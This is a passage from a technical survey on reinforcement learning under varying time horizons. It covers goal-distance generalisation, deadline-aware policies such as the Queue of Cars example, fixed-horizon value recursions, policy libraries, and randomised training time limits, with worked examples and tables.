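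They then corrected the estimates by repeatedly replacing each $d(s,g)$ with the shortest total through any intermediate cell, until nothing changed. This forces the estimates to obey the triangle inequality. The corrected policy reached distant goals almost as reliably as near ones, and adding a planner did not improve it further. The result is unsurprising, since the correction is close to a standard shortest-path algorithm, but it shows that enforcing the triangle inequality is what matters for reaching distant goals.

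The effect was weaker with neural networks. A network whose structure guarantees the triangle inequality kept about 80% of its success each time the distance doubled, compared with about 50% for networks that measured distance as a straight line between learned representations. Trained methods that gained less from a planner also tended to do better at long distances. A policy that moves at random was the exception. It is perfectly planning-invariant because it ignores the goal, but it fails at distant goals because it isn't good at reaching near ones either.

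The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods kept part of their success, but none kept all of it. In two harder settings, a winding maze for the four-legged robot and an open area for a humanoid, they again trained on goals within 10 metres and tested on goals up to 50 metres away. The network with the built-in triangle inequality again generalised better than the standard one.

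These experiments support the link between planning invariance and reach, but they cover only navigation. Myers and colleagues list robotic manipulation and language-based agents among the settings still to test. Where the route is obvious, a simpler way to cover a long distance is to keep moving the target ahead of the robot, as in ANYmal's 100-metre walk, so that the policy never receives a distant goal.

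### When training on distant goals harms near ones

A designer might include distant goals in training to avoid this problem, but *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, October 2026) reports that doing so can make a policy worse at reaching near goals.

Training a policy only on recorded episodes usually relies on *hindsight relabelling*, which takes a recorded action and treats a state the agent reached some steps later as if it had been the goal. The number of steps between the action and that state determines how distant the training goals are.

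An ordinary test cannot show whether distant training goals harm a policy, because distant test goals are harder anyway. Zhou and colleagues therefore separated three horizons: the distance of the goals in training, the distance of the goal the policy receives at any moment in use, and the length of the whole task. All policies attempted the same task, and a planner with perfect knowledge of it gave them the same series of optimal subgoals at a fixed distance, so any difference in success came from training.

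Policies trained only to imitate the recorded actions became much worse as the training goals moved further away, even though every subgoal in the test was near. Policies trained with reinforcement learning declined less, and how much less depended on the algorithm.

The drop in performance depended on more than how distant the goals were. Performance could stay strong when the researchers favoured near goals but included some distant ones. Every algorithm did worse when they mixed in goals unrelated to the recorded episode.

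They attribute this to distant goals giving little information about which action to take now. Suppose the recorded episodes show a robot arm putting three cubes in place, starting with each cube equally often. A goal state from shortly after the first move shows which cube the arm picked up, which is 1.58 bits of information about that move. A goal state with all three cubes in place is the same whichever cube the arm moved first, so it gives no information about the first move.

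Zhou and colleagues proved that this quantity, the mutual information $I(A; G \mid S)$ between the action $A$ and the goal $G$ given the state $S$, never increases as the goal moves further into the future, if the recorded behaviour depended only on the current state. They also bounded how much a trained policy can depend on the goal:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi^*, \beta)^2\right] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_Q^2\right]}{8\alpha^2} + I(A; G \mid S)$$

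Here $\pi^*$ is the policy that training aims for, and $\beta$ is the recorded behaviour averaged over all goals. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how far apart their action probabilities are, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\Delta_Q$ is the difference in value between the best and worst recorded actions. A smaller $\alpha$ makes training rely more on values. If the right side is close to zero, the policy has to behave almost as if it had no goal.

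Imitation has only the second term. Reinforcement learning also has the first, which would explain why it was affected less. But that term shrinks with distance to the goal too. If reaching the goal earns 1 point and $\gamma = 0.99$, wasting one step lowers the discounted return by about 0.009 points when the goal is 10 steps away and by 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away.

The bound explains why a policy would ignore distant goals, but not why the same policy would ignore near ones, which still reveal a lot about the right action. To explain that, Zhou and colleagues changed the trained networks' inputs slightly and measured how much the action changed. In networks trained on more distant goals, the goal accounted for a smaller share of the response and the state for a larger one, whether the test goal was near or far. The networks apparently learned to rely on the state regardless of the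 goal's distance. Zhou and colleagues caution that this measure captures only the response to small changes and is not an estimate of mutual information.

To test whether the habit causes the failures, they trained a separate policy on near goals only and used it as a teacher. The policy trained on all goals had to match how strongly the teacher's actions responded to changes in the state. Adding this requirement to the method raised success from 40% to 57% on a task with two cubes and from 4% to 30% with three.

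The largest gain was in moving one cube with two others nearby as distractions, where success rose from 18% to 74%. This supports the explanation, although the teacher may also help in other ways. The method still succeeded only 3% of the time with four cubes and 15% of the time on one of the puzzles, where a simpler algorithm reached 95%.

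## Shorter deadlines and policies that are told the deadline

Under a shorter time limit, an agent reaches few places that it did not visit in training. But it should now act differently in familiar places, for instance by settling for a closer reward or accepting more risk, and many policies cannot make that change.

### Three policies with too little time

In the corridor with two exits, an agent that trained with ample time walks right, towards the exit worth 50. Under a three-step deadline, it is one cell short of that exit when time runs out and earns −3, whereas going left would have earned 19.

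A policy without a clock cannot avoid this loss because it cannot tell a short deadline from a long one. Guin and Bhatnagar (2022) note in *A Policy Gradient Approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the best policies for a finite horizon in general vary with time. Their algorithm learns a policy that depends on the stage of the episode, but only for one fixed limit.

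A policy with an elapsed-time clock has a similar problem. The clock starts at zero whatever the limit, so the policy sets off at its usual pace and the episode ends before its final phase. A robot that saves a dive for the last step loses little, but a delivery robot that learned to spend 150 steps loading and 50 driving delivers nothing in a 100-step episode. The operator could start the clock at 100, which would give the correct time left. But the robot would then be empty, whereas in training it was always two-thirds loaded when the clock read 100.

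A remaining-time clock has the same weakness. If training episodes ran to the limit, the policy was trained on every smaller reading, but only in states typical of late in an episode. If episodes ended early, it may not have been trained on the smallest readings at all. With a training limit of ten steps in the corridor, a trained agent leaves by the right-hand exit on its fourth step, so readings below 7 are rare. The network has not been trained on a reading of 3 in the starting cell, so its response there is an extrapolation.

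Varying the starting state reduces this problem if some starts are further from the goal than usual, because the agent then passes through the ordinary starting state with less time left.

### The Queue of Cars

Pardo and colleagues built a task, the Queue of Cars, in which the right amount of risk depends on the time left. A car is stuck in a queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step the driver can stay in the queue, which moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5, or overtake, which moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1, ending the episode. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit, so without discounting, a policy's value is its chance of getting there. Pardo and colleagues do not say what happens in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts, so the figures below assume that the car keeps its place.

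| Steps allowed | Always stay in the queue | Always overtake | Best policy that knows the steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 13% | 13% |
| 12 | 7% | 34% | 40% |
| 18 | 59% | 35% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 35% | 100% |

With nine steps, the car has to advance on every one. It does so with probability $0.5^9$ if it stays in the queue and $0.8^9$ if it always overtakes. Extra time makes the queue a safe choice but does little for a driver who always overtakes. That driver has an 8/9 chance of passing each slot without crashing, so the chance of passing all nine is about 35% even with no time limit.

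The best policy chooses between staying in the queue and overtaking according to the time left. Nine slots from the exit, it overtakes only with 12 or fewer steps remaining. Five slots away it overtakes with 7 or fewer, and one slot away only on the last step. The turnpike integer of this task is therefore 13. An agent trained with no effective deadline learns to stay in the queue, which is the right choice at the start for any deadline of 13 steps or more, as long as the agent can still switch to overtaking later.

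Suppose an agent that observes elapsed time has learned the best policy for 18 steps, but is then given only 12. It starts as though 18 steps remained and stays in the queue. By the time it would overtake, too few steps remain to reach the exit. Its chance of arriving is 7%, the same as if it had never learned to overtake, although 40% was possible in 12 steps.

With a correct remaining-time clock, the agent could achieve the 40%, but only if it has learned what to do nine slots from the exit with 12 steps left. In 18-step training, an agent following the best policy is in that situation only if the queue fails to move six times in a row, which happens in one episode in 64. It is nine slots away with 9 steps left in about one episode in 64,000. Exploration early in training adds some experience of these situations, but a network may still have to extrapolate to them. Starting some episodes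 several slots further back would give the agent much more of this experience.

Pardo and colleagues trained PPO agents on this task with and without the remaining time as an input. The agents that received it learned to choose optimally as the remaining time and the distance to the exit changed. The others learned fixed, suboptimal combinations of safe and dangerous actions by position, which varied with the random seed.

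That variety probably arises because training doesn't favor any one arrangement over another. If a policy always makes the same choice in a given slot, the total travel time is the sum of nine independent waiting times, so overtaking in the first slot is exactly as good as overtaking in the last. With an 18-step limit, the best such policy overtakes in exactly one of the nine slots, no matter which, and arrives 60% of the time, compared with 79% for the best policy with a clock.

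Pardo and colleagues compared the probabilities with which the agents chose each action, but do not report a test under a deadline that differed from training. Nor do they report one for their larger experiment, which added the remaining time to PPO's input on 19 standard control tasks, nearly all with 1,000-step episodes. The added input significantly improved performance and stability. Agents without a clock often kept pace at first and then levelled off, because better agents reach the time limit more often, and these endings confuse an agent that cannot see the time. These results show that the clock helps an agent learn under the time limit it is trained with. The Queue of Cars task shows that it also lets an agent adjust its risk within an episode, as a shorter deadline requires.

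### A set of values for every number of steps

To act well under any deadline, an agent needs to know how good each action is for each number of steps left. It could treat the remaining time as part of the state and apply an ordinary learning algorithm. Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, showed that this works but is inefficient. It does not use the prior knowledge that the remaining time always falls by one per step and, in many tasks, does not affect the reward or the next state.

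Harada's alternative builds the values for $n$ steps from the values for $n-1$:

$$Q_1(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r], \qquad Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \max_{a'} Q_{n-1}(s',a')\right]$$

where $r$ is the next reward and $s'$ the next state. This is the recursion behind the turnpike theorem without the discount factor, except that the agent learns the values from experience and does not need to know the probabilities.

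When a car in the Queue of Cars is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is worth 0.8 and staying is worth 0.5, so the driver should overtake. With two steps left, staying is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$, because a car that fails to move can still overtake on the last step. Overtaking is worth $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$, so the driver should stay. Repeating this calculation for every slot and number of steps gives the last column of the table.

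The recursion uses experience efficiently because one observation, such as the car overtaking and moving from five slots away to four, improves the estimates for every number of remaining steps. An algorithm that treats the remaining time as an ordinary part of the state would improve only one of those estimates. Updating them all together works only if rewards and movements do not depend on time. Pardo and colleagues gave the network the remaining time as an input because they wanted to cover tasks where rewards or movements do depend on time, such as driving on a road that becomes busier during the episode.

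A policy built this way can also handle a deadline that changes during the run. If the driver learns halfway that only 6 steps remain instead of 15, the agent switches from $Q_{15}$ to $Q_6$ in its current state.

In *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2020) used the same recursion with a neural network, aiming for stable learning. An ordinary value estimate bootstraps from itself, so an error can feed back and grow. In their method, the estimate for each horizon bootstraps only from the estimate for a horizon one step shorter, down to a horizon of zero steps, where the value is known to be zero.

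Their network had one set of outputs for each horizon from 1 to 64 steps, with shared inner layers. On a simulated lunar landing, over 30 runs of 500,000 frames each, it improved more steadily than DQN. Neither method used a *target network*, the slowly updated copy that normally stabilises DQN. DQN diverged immediately when the researchers removed discounting.

The agent always acted on the 64-step values, as if it had 64 steps left, and De Asis and colleagues did not test it with deadlines. The trained network also outputs values for every shorter horizon, so an agent could act on the values for the number of steps it has left. It is still unknown whether those values are accurate in the states where an agent with a short deadline would need them, but testing this would take little compute.

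The amount of computation grows with the longest deadline because the agent makes one update per horizon for each step of experience, although it can make these updates in parallel. A longer horizon can also make learning worse. In a maze where a random move replaced the agent's choice 75% of the time, the best policy needed about 62 steps on average. Over 100 episodes, an agent that looked 16 steps ahead did considerably better than agents that looked 32 or 48 steps ahead, while 8 steps was too few. De Asis and colleagues had expected this because predictions about distant steps add mostly noise in such a random maze.

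### A library of policies

A person choosing where to have lunch may want the best restaurant on one day and the best one within five minutes' walk on another. Reinke (2020), in *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, uses this example to define a *Time Adaptive MDP*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard description of a task by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities.) To this he adds a set of objectives, each a function $f(G, K)$ of the total reward $G$ and the number of steps $K$ taken to finish. An objective must favour more reward and less time. For lunch without a limit it is simply $f = G$. With a five-step limit it might be

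$$f(G,K) = \begin{cases} G & \text{if } K \le 5 \\ -10 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent is told at the start of each episode which objective applies. There may be infinitely many objectives, and each may come up only once, so the agent has no time to practise a new one.

Reinke's solution is to learn a library of policies in advance. For each policy $i$, the agent also learns the expected total reward $G_i$ and the expected number of steps $K_i$ from each state. At the start of an episode, it chooses the policy with the highest $f(G_i, K_i)$, or the quickest of these if several tie.

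He proposes two ways to fill the library. The *Independent γ-Ensemble* learns one policy for each of several discount factors. In the corridor, a policy with $\gamma = 0.5$ goes left, with an expected outcome of 19 points in one step, and one with $\gamma = 0.9$ goes right, with an expected outcome of 46 points in four steps. Under a three-step deadline, the selection rule picks the policy that goes left, and the agent earns 19 points without further training.

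The *n-Step Ensemble* learns one policy for each number of steps, using Harada's recursion. It adds the condition that the agent should finish the task within $n$ steps if it can, and otherwise as soon as possible. An agent that starts with the 12-step policy uses the 11-step policy on the next move, and so on down to one. The γ-Ensemble keeps the policy it chooses for the whole episode, so its actions after that choice don't depend on the time left.

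Reinke tested both on a small grid with seven goals, where more distant goals gave higher rewards and one move in ten went in a random direction. He used nine objectives, including the highest total reward, the highest reward within seven steps or within five, and the highest reward per step. Each objective applied in turn for 6,000 episodes, and he repeated the sequence 100 times. For comparison, he trained ordinary Q-learning separately for each objective, with the elapsed time as part of its state.

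Both ensembles learned their libraries in fewer than 1,000 episodes during the first objective and adapted to each later one immediately. Q-learning needed about 3,000 episodes for each objective. Part of that difference arises because the experiment phased out random exploration by episode 1,000 for the ensembles and by episode 3,000 for Q-learning, but the immediate adaptation does not depend on this schedule. The ensembles' final performance was better than Q-learning's on five objectives and about equal on three. On the five-step deadline, Q-learning slightly outperformed the γ-Ensemble but not the n-Step Ensemble.

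The γ-Ensemble fell short there because no discount factor produces the right policy. Suppose an agent can collect 10 points in one step, 12 in four or 20 in six. Under a deadline of four or five steps, it should take the 12. But 10 is worth more than 12 with a discount factor below about 0.94, and 20 is worth more than 12 with any factor above about 0.77. No discount factor makes 12 the best choice, so the library does not contain that policy and the agent collects only 10. In Reinke's grid, the best goal under the five-step limit was an option of this kind.

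The γ-Ensemble's other gap appears when an agent can collect reward without finishing. In Reinke's example, the agent can stay where it is for 2 points per step, or walk two steps to an exit worth 1 point. Staying is better under every discount factor, so none of the γ-Ensemble's policies ever leaves. The n-Step Ensemble can handle this case because its four-step policy stays twice and then walks out, for 5 points in total. However, it needs a task with discrete steps, while the γ-Ensemble can also work in continuous time.

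The selection rule also has a weakness, because it applies the objective to average outcomes. In the Queue of Cars, the γ-Ensemble would contain exactly two policies. With a discount factor above 6/7 the agent always stays in the queue, and below it the agent always overtakes. Staying takes 18 steps on average and always succeeds eventually. Overtaking ends after about 6.5 steps on average, with a 35% chance of success. If the objective is to arrive within 17 steps, the rule rejects staying because its average is 18 steps, and selects overtaking. But a car that stays in the queue arrives within 17 steps half of the time.

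Reinke acknowledges that the rule is an approximation, though often a good one. Learning the probability of finishing by each deadline would avoid the error, and Harada's recursion does this when the only reward is for arriving. Both ensembles stored their values in tables, and Reinke left neural networks for later work.

### Commands with a deadline

A single network can take the place of a library if the deadline is one of its inputs. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to follow commands of the form "obtain this much reward in this many steps". The name refers to the role of the reward, which is something an ordinary value network predicts and this network receives as an input. The network estimates

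$$P(A = a \mid R_h = d,\; S = s)$$

which is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it went on to collect a reward of $d$ over the next $h$ steps. In one of their small examples, the same state calls for one action if the agent wants 1 point in a single step and for another if it wants 1 point in two steps.

Training uses hindsight relabelling, but labels each recorded action with the total reward and number of steps from that action to the end of its episode instead of a goal. When the trained agent acts, it subtracts each reward it receives from the reward still wanted and one from the steps left, keeping the steps left at one or more. The deadline command therefore gives the agent its remaining time along with a reward target.

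Srivastava and colleagues varied the reward in the command to test whether their agents followed it. For one lunar-lander agent, the requested and obtained rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. Another scored above 200 for almost any request. In these lander tests, they kept the commanded number of steps at its value from the end of training. In a game where the agent earns a point for each step it survives, they set the number of steps equal to the requested reward, so both changed together. None of these tests shows what an agent does when it must achieve the same result in half the time.

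They also found that a plain network, with the command added to its inputs, was very hard to train reliably. Such a network can easily learn to ignore the command, especially early in training, when the agent's experience is not very varied. Networks in which the command multiplies the signals from the observation worked better. A policy given a deadline as an input may also learn to ignore it, because training does little to make the network use the deadline if it seldom changes the best action.

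A recorded success may also have been lucky. Suppose a car in the queue chose between staying and overtaking at random, and the training data include its rare nine-step successes. It advanced on every move in those runs, and 62% of the advances came from overtaking, since $0.8/(0.8+0.5) = 0.62$. A network that reproduces these proportions reaches the exit in nine steps only 3% of the time, whereas always overtaking would succeed 13% of the time. Further rounds of training on the agent's own successes would move it towards overtaking. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight gives examples of how a command can be fulfilled, not the best way to fulfil it. Training may also fail to settle, according to *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022).

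*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) keeps the same countdown but allows a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to choose the actions in place of a neural network.

The time input can also set a robot's pace. Jia and Chen (2025), in *Time-Aware Policy Learning for Adaptive and Punctual Robot Control*, give a manipulation policy the remaining time and a *time ratio*, a command that changes how fast time appears to pass inside the policy. They present the ratio as a way for a person to make the robot more cautious or more aggressive, much as the joystick did for ANYmal. They also suggest that a robot that can use spare time can absorb disturbances that would otherwise require retraining.

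Few robot policies have such a control. *Chronos Policy* (2026) trains robots with the times when the sensors captured each observation and when each action should happen. Performing the same behaviour faster or slower than in the demonstrations remains future work.

### The cost of a deadline input

All of these methods need someone to report the deadline correctly. With no limit, the best policy for the Queue of Cars needs no clock, but under a deadline, a reading that is too high or too low can hurt performance. If the operator reports 18 steps when there are 12, the car stays in the queue too long, as it did with the elapsed-time clock. If the operator reports 9 when there are 18, the car overtakes from the start. If it keeps overtaking even when the reading shows too few steps left to arrive, it succeeds 35% of the time, when 79% was possible.

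A deadline counted in steps also depends on how long each step lasts. For a policy trained at 50 decisions per second, 100 steps take two seconds. If the robot's computer manages only 25 decisions per second, they take four, and an operator who converts a two-second deadline at the old rate tells the policy it has 100 steps when it has only 50. Pardo and colleagues suggest using clock time instead of step counts for robots, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest the same for their commands.

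When the deadline is unknown, a low estimate makes the agent take risks it may not need, and a high estimate may leave its work unfinished.

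## Training with randomised time limits

A designer who does not know the deployment horizon can sample a new time limit $T$ for each training episode. If the limit is hidden from the policy, training can only produce one compromise that does well on average. If the policy receives the limit as an input, it can behave differently for each deadline.

In the corridor with two exits, suppose the time limit $T$ is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. Going right earns 46 if the limit is at least 4, and −1, −2 or −3 if it is 1, 2 or 3, for an average of 31.6. Going left always earns 19. An agent that isn't given the limit should therefore always go right, even though this earns −3 when the limit is 3. An agent that is given the limit goes left when it is 3 or less and right otherwise, for an average of 37.9.

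The compromise can also be worse than training with one long limit. If the longest limit is 5 steps, going right averages 17.2, so an agent that can't see the limit learns to go left. It still goes left when it has unlimited time, even though two in five of its training episodes were long enough to reach the exit worth 50.

Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$ under the limit $T$. Announcing the limit can never lower the best achievable average, because

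$$\mathbb{E}_T\left[\max_\pi J_T(\pi)\right] \ge \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_T\left[J_T(\pi)\right].$$

An agent that receives the limit can always ignore it, so its best policy performs at least as well as the best policy of an agent that doesn't receive it. They perform equally well when the same policy is best for every limit, as in a task where the robot should keep walking.

### Why a hidden limit acts as a discount

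Number the steps of an episode from 1 and let $r_t$ be the expected reward at step $t$ if the episode is still running. With a limit of $m$ steps the agent collects $r_1 + \dots + r_m$. Averaging over the possible limits and then grouping the terms by step gives

$$\sum_{m \ge 1} P(T = m) \sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t = \sum_{t \ge 1} r_t \sum_{m \ge t} P(T = m) = \sum_{t \ge 1} P(T \ge t)\, r_t.$$

The reward at step $t$ is thus weighted by the *survival probability* $P(T \ge t)$, the chance that the episode lasts at least $t$ steps. This weight acts as a discount, although the agent is maximising an undiscounted total. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) derives this equivalence and builds a learning algorithm on it.

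In the simplest case, the episode stops after each step with the same probability $p$. Then $P(T \ge t) = (1-p)^{t-1}$, which is ordinary discounting with $\gamma = 1 - p$. The next step counts for $1 - p$ times as much as the present one however long the episode has lasted, so a policy that ignores the step number can be optimal. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) contrasts this well-known result with finite horizons and with discount factors that change over time, where the best policy may have to depend on the step.

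Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, trace the equivalence between discounting and a constant stopping chance to Derman (1970), and caution that it holds only in expectation. For a robot that earns 1 point per step, an endless run with $\gamma = 0.99$ has a discounted return of exactly 100. With a 1% chance of stopping at each step and no discounting, the return is the length of the episode, which averages 100 but has a standard deviation of about 99.5. An algorithm that learns from complete returns gets a much noisier signal under random stopping, even though the best policy is the same.

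The derivation also assumes that the limit does not depend on what the agent does. Ending an episode at a fall or an exit causes no difficulty, because the later rewards count as zero. But a rule that stops an episode after five minutes without a reward breaks the assumption, because the agent can postpone the stop by earning one.

Ribera Borrell and colleagues study such cases, in which the policy influences when the episode ends. They show that the expected return is the average reward per step multiplied by the expected number of steps, and that the policy gradient should also include the expected number of steps as a factor. Many algorithms omit this factor and rely on the learning rate to absorb it, but the factor changes as the policy does. If a walking robot improves from falling at step 20 to lasting 1,000 steps, omitting the factor makes the effective learning rate 50 times smaller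 over the course of training. Including it improved performance in most of their experiments, especially the speed of convergence.

### The Last Moment problem with a hidden limit

Randomness alone does not remove a badly timed final move. Take an agent in the Last Moment problem that can count steps but does not know the limit, and let the limit be any number from 1 to $N$ with equal probability. If it jumps on step $k$, at most $m = N - k + 1$ steps remain, including the jump itself. Weighting each reward by its survival probability, the jump is worth

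$$\frac{1}{N}\left(m - \frac{m(m-1)}{2}\right) = \frac{m(3-m)}{2N}.$$

This is $1/N$ for $m = 1$ and $m = 2$, zero for $m = 3$, and negative for larger $m$. The agent therefore does best to jump on step $N-1$ or step $N$. Most episodes end before then, so it often never jumps, but waiting carries no penalty.

With $N = 10$, the expected reward is 0.1, compared with 1 for an agent that receives the limit. In a 20-step episode, the agent scores −9 if it learned to jump on step 10 and −10 if it learned to jump on step 9. The agent trained with a fixed limit of 10 also scores −9, so training with a random limit did not improve the score.

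The result is different with a constant stopping chance. Once the agent has reached any step, jumping there is worth

$$1 - \left[(1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots\right] = 1 - \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{2p-1}{p}.$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so when episodes average more than two steps the agent never jumps and scores 0 under every limit, like the clockless agent that stays put.

The table compares two hidden limits that both average 5.5 steps. One is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, and the other has a constant chance of about 18% of stopping the episode at each step. The value of a jump is the expected reward from that point on, given that the episode has reached it.

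| Step reached | Uniform: chance that it is the last | Uniform: value of jumping | Constant: chance that it is the last | Constant: value of jumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −3.5 | 18% | −3.5 |
| 5 | 17% | −1.5 | 18% | −3.5 |
| 8 | 33% | 0 | 18% | −3.5 |
| 9 | 50% | +0.5 | 18% | −3.5 |
| 10 | 100% | +1 | 18% | −3.5 |

Under the uniform limit, the chance of stopping rises with each step, so a high step count is good evidence that the episode is about to end. The elapsed-time clock therefore still helps an agent predict the end, as it did under a fixed limit, and stops helping only if the chance of stopping is the same at every step. In practice a simulator will also have a hard maximum, but with a 1% stopping chance per step and a maximum of 1,000 steps, fewer than 1 episode in 20,000 gets that far, so an agent has almost no opportunity to learn a final move there.

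The chance of stopping can also fall as an episode goes on. Suppose half of the episodes stop with a probability of 50% per step and the other half with a probability of 1%. On the first step, the chance of stopping is 25.5%. An episode that reaches its eleventh step is almost certainly from the 1% group, so its chance of stopping is now about 1%, and the agent should be much more patient than at the start.

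*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives a continuous version of this example. The stopping rate is constant within each episode, but the agent does not know it and has only a belief about it, in the form of a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The survival probability is then

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{(1 + t/\beta)^{\alpha}},$$

which falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the hyperbolic curve that psychologists often use to describe human impatience.

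A designer who wants a policy for a task with no deadline, and doesn't want it to take time as an input, therefore has a reason to end training episodes with a constant probability at each step instead of drawing time limits uniformly from a range, the more obvious choice. Piunovskiy also cites 1996 work by Iida and Mori on turnpike theorems for other random horizons.

### Planning for the average length

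Replacing a random time limit with its average can produce a poor policy. If episodes stop with a probability of 5% per step, they last 20 steps on average, but 36% are still running after step 20. In the Last Moment problem, an agent that plans for exactly 20 steps jumps on the twentieth. It reaches that step in 38% of episodes and then loses 18 points on average, for an overall average of about −6.8, compared with 0 for staying put.

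Mandal and colleagues tested the shortcut on Taxi, a standard test problem in which a driver collects and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid. The driver earns 20 points for a delivery, loses 1 for each step, and loses 10 for picking up or setting down in the wrong place. They drew the length of each of 100 episodes from a known distribution and did not reveal the length to the learner.

Their algorithm keeps a separate table of action values for each step of the episode and discounts from one step to the next by $P(T \ge t+1)/P(T \ge t)$. The tables stop once the remaining survival probabilities have a negligible sum. For a 5% chance of stopping at each step and 100 episodes, their formula gives a cutoff of about 90 steps, more than four times the average episode length. The comparison algorithms assumed a fixed horizon of 10, 20 or 30 steps, each with two ways of encouraging exploration.

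Regret was the gap between the reward collected and the most that any policy could have collected given how long each episode turned out to be. Over 10 trials, the new algorithm had less regret than all six alternatives when the average length was 20 or 40 steps, even though some of the alternatives assumed 20 steps when that was the true average. It also did better when episodes were less likely to continue after the first step than after later ones. When the average was 10 steps, or when lengths followed a power law, it only matched the best alternative.

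Mandal and colleagues study how quickly an agent learns when episode lengths follow the same distribution in training and in use, but their experiment shows that an agent can lose reward by assuming a distribution with the right average and the wrong shape. They also prove that the algorithm can learn the distribution as it runs, since each finished episode gives one observed length.

### Announced limits

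If the policy receives the limit as an input, random limits help in a different way, by giving the agent practice in ordinary situations with unusually little time left. In the Queue of Cars, an agent trained with a fixed limit of 18 steps is almost never nine slots from the exit with only nine steps left. If the limit is drawn uniformly from 1 to 18, one episode in 18 starts in that situation.

A hidden limit gives no such benefit, even though the episodes are just as varied. If the chance of stopping is constant and below 1 in 7, the equivalent discount factor is above 6/7, so the best policy in the Queue of Cars always stays in the queue, whether one step or a hundred remain.

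The car needs at least nine steps to reach the exit, so with limits drawn from 1 to 18, eight in every 18 episodes cannot earn any reward. Drawing limits from 9 upwards avoids this waste. The range should also include deadlines at which the best action changes, which in this task means limits on both sides of the turnpike integer, 13. Otherwise the network may learn to ignore the time input.

The policy also needs as input either the number of steps remaining or both the number elapsed and the limit. When limits vary between episodes, neither the number of steps elapsed nor the fraction of the episode completed determines on its own how many steps remain.

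The turnpike theorem offers a way to use such a policy with limits longer than any in training. An operator can hold the time-remaining input at the largest trained value until the true time remaining falls to that value, then let it count down. A car trained with limits of up to 18 steps can be given 1,000 steps by setting the input to 18 for the first 982 and then counting down normally. If there is no deadline, the input stays at 18.

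This is safe only if the largest time limit used in training is at least the turnpike integer, which the designer usually does not know. The later states must also resemble those seen in training, which they do not when a robot drifts off course.

### Runs longer than any in training

A random limit can bring some late states into training, but how many depends on the distribution of limits. The table shows the share of training steps that occur after a given point in the episode, for three ways of choosing the limit. All three limits average 100 steps, so they use the same amount of simulation per episode on average. The figures assume that nothing else ends an episode.

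| Limit in training | After step 100 | After step 300 | After step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform from 1 to 199 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant 1% chance of stopping | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |

A constant chance of stopping at each step sets no maximum episode length, but very long episodes almost never occur. With a 1% chance, about two episodes in a billion last the 2,000 steps that the drifting robot takes to reach the wall.

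Random limits also do not correct the error in the value estimates if the algorithm treats each cut as the end of the task. For the robot that earns 1 point per step, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% chance of a cut after each step, the estimate is $1/(1 - 0.9801) \approx 50$ when it should be 100.

An estimator that has no clock and uses one-step updates also reaches 50 under a fixed limit of 100 steps or the uniform limit in the table. In each case one step in 100 is the last of its episode, and these updates depend only on that proportion.

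Bootstrapping when the time limit cuts off an episode corrects the value estimate, but the random limit then no longer discounts future rewards. It only affects which states the agent visits, and the survival-probability derivation no longer applies. If the task itself can end at any step, for example because a battery has a 1% chance of failing per step, the algorithm should not bootstrap at those endings, and the chance of failure provides all the discounting.

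### Staggered starts and lengthening schedules

Setting each simulated robot's step counter to a random value at the start of training resembles randomising the time limit but is a different technique. It applies when many robots train in parallel. If they all start at step 0 with a limit of 1,000 and none of them falls, they all reach the limit together. With 24 steps per robot in each batch, as in Rudin and colleagues' set-up for ANYmal, the resets all arrive in about one batch in 42, and every batch covers only one narrow stretch of the episode. Random starting values spread the resets out.

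A staggered start shortens only each robot's first episode. After that, every episode again lasts 1,000 steps, and a robot with a clock can still learn that episodes end at step 1,000. The technique makes batches more varied but does little to prepare the policy for a different limit.

Varying the timing of events within an episode is also different from varying the episode's length. In *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent to count laps, not just measure elapsed time, so they varied the number of laps, their duration and the pauses between them. But they padded every episode to 666 steps, so the agent had no practice with an uncertain end.

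The other technique is a schedule, which changes the limit as training proceeds. All episodes at a given point in training have the same limit, and the final agent has practised most recently with the last one. *Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes adjusting episode length during training, always keeping it below the full length, on the grounds that episode length can strongly influence how efficiently agents learn.

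Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Math Problems Hard for Reinforcement Learning*, compared fixed time limits with a lengthening schedule on a search problem from group theory. A group can be described by a few generators (its basic symbols) and a list of words in those symbols that must equal the identity. The Andrews–Curtis conjecture is that, when a description of the trivial group, which has only one element, has as many words as generators, a few kinds of elementary move can always turn it into the simplest possible one.

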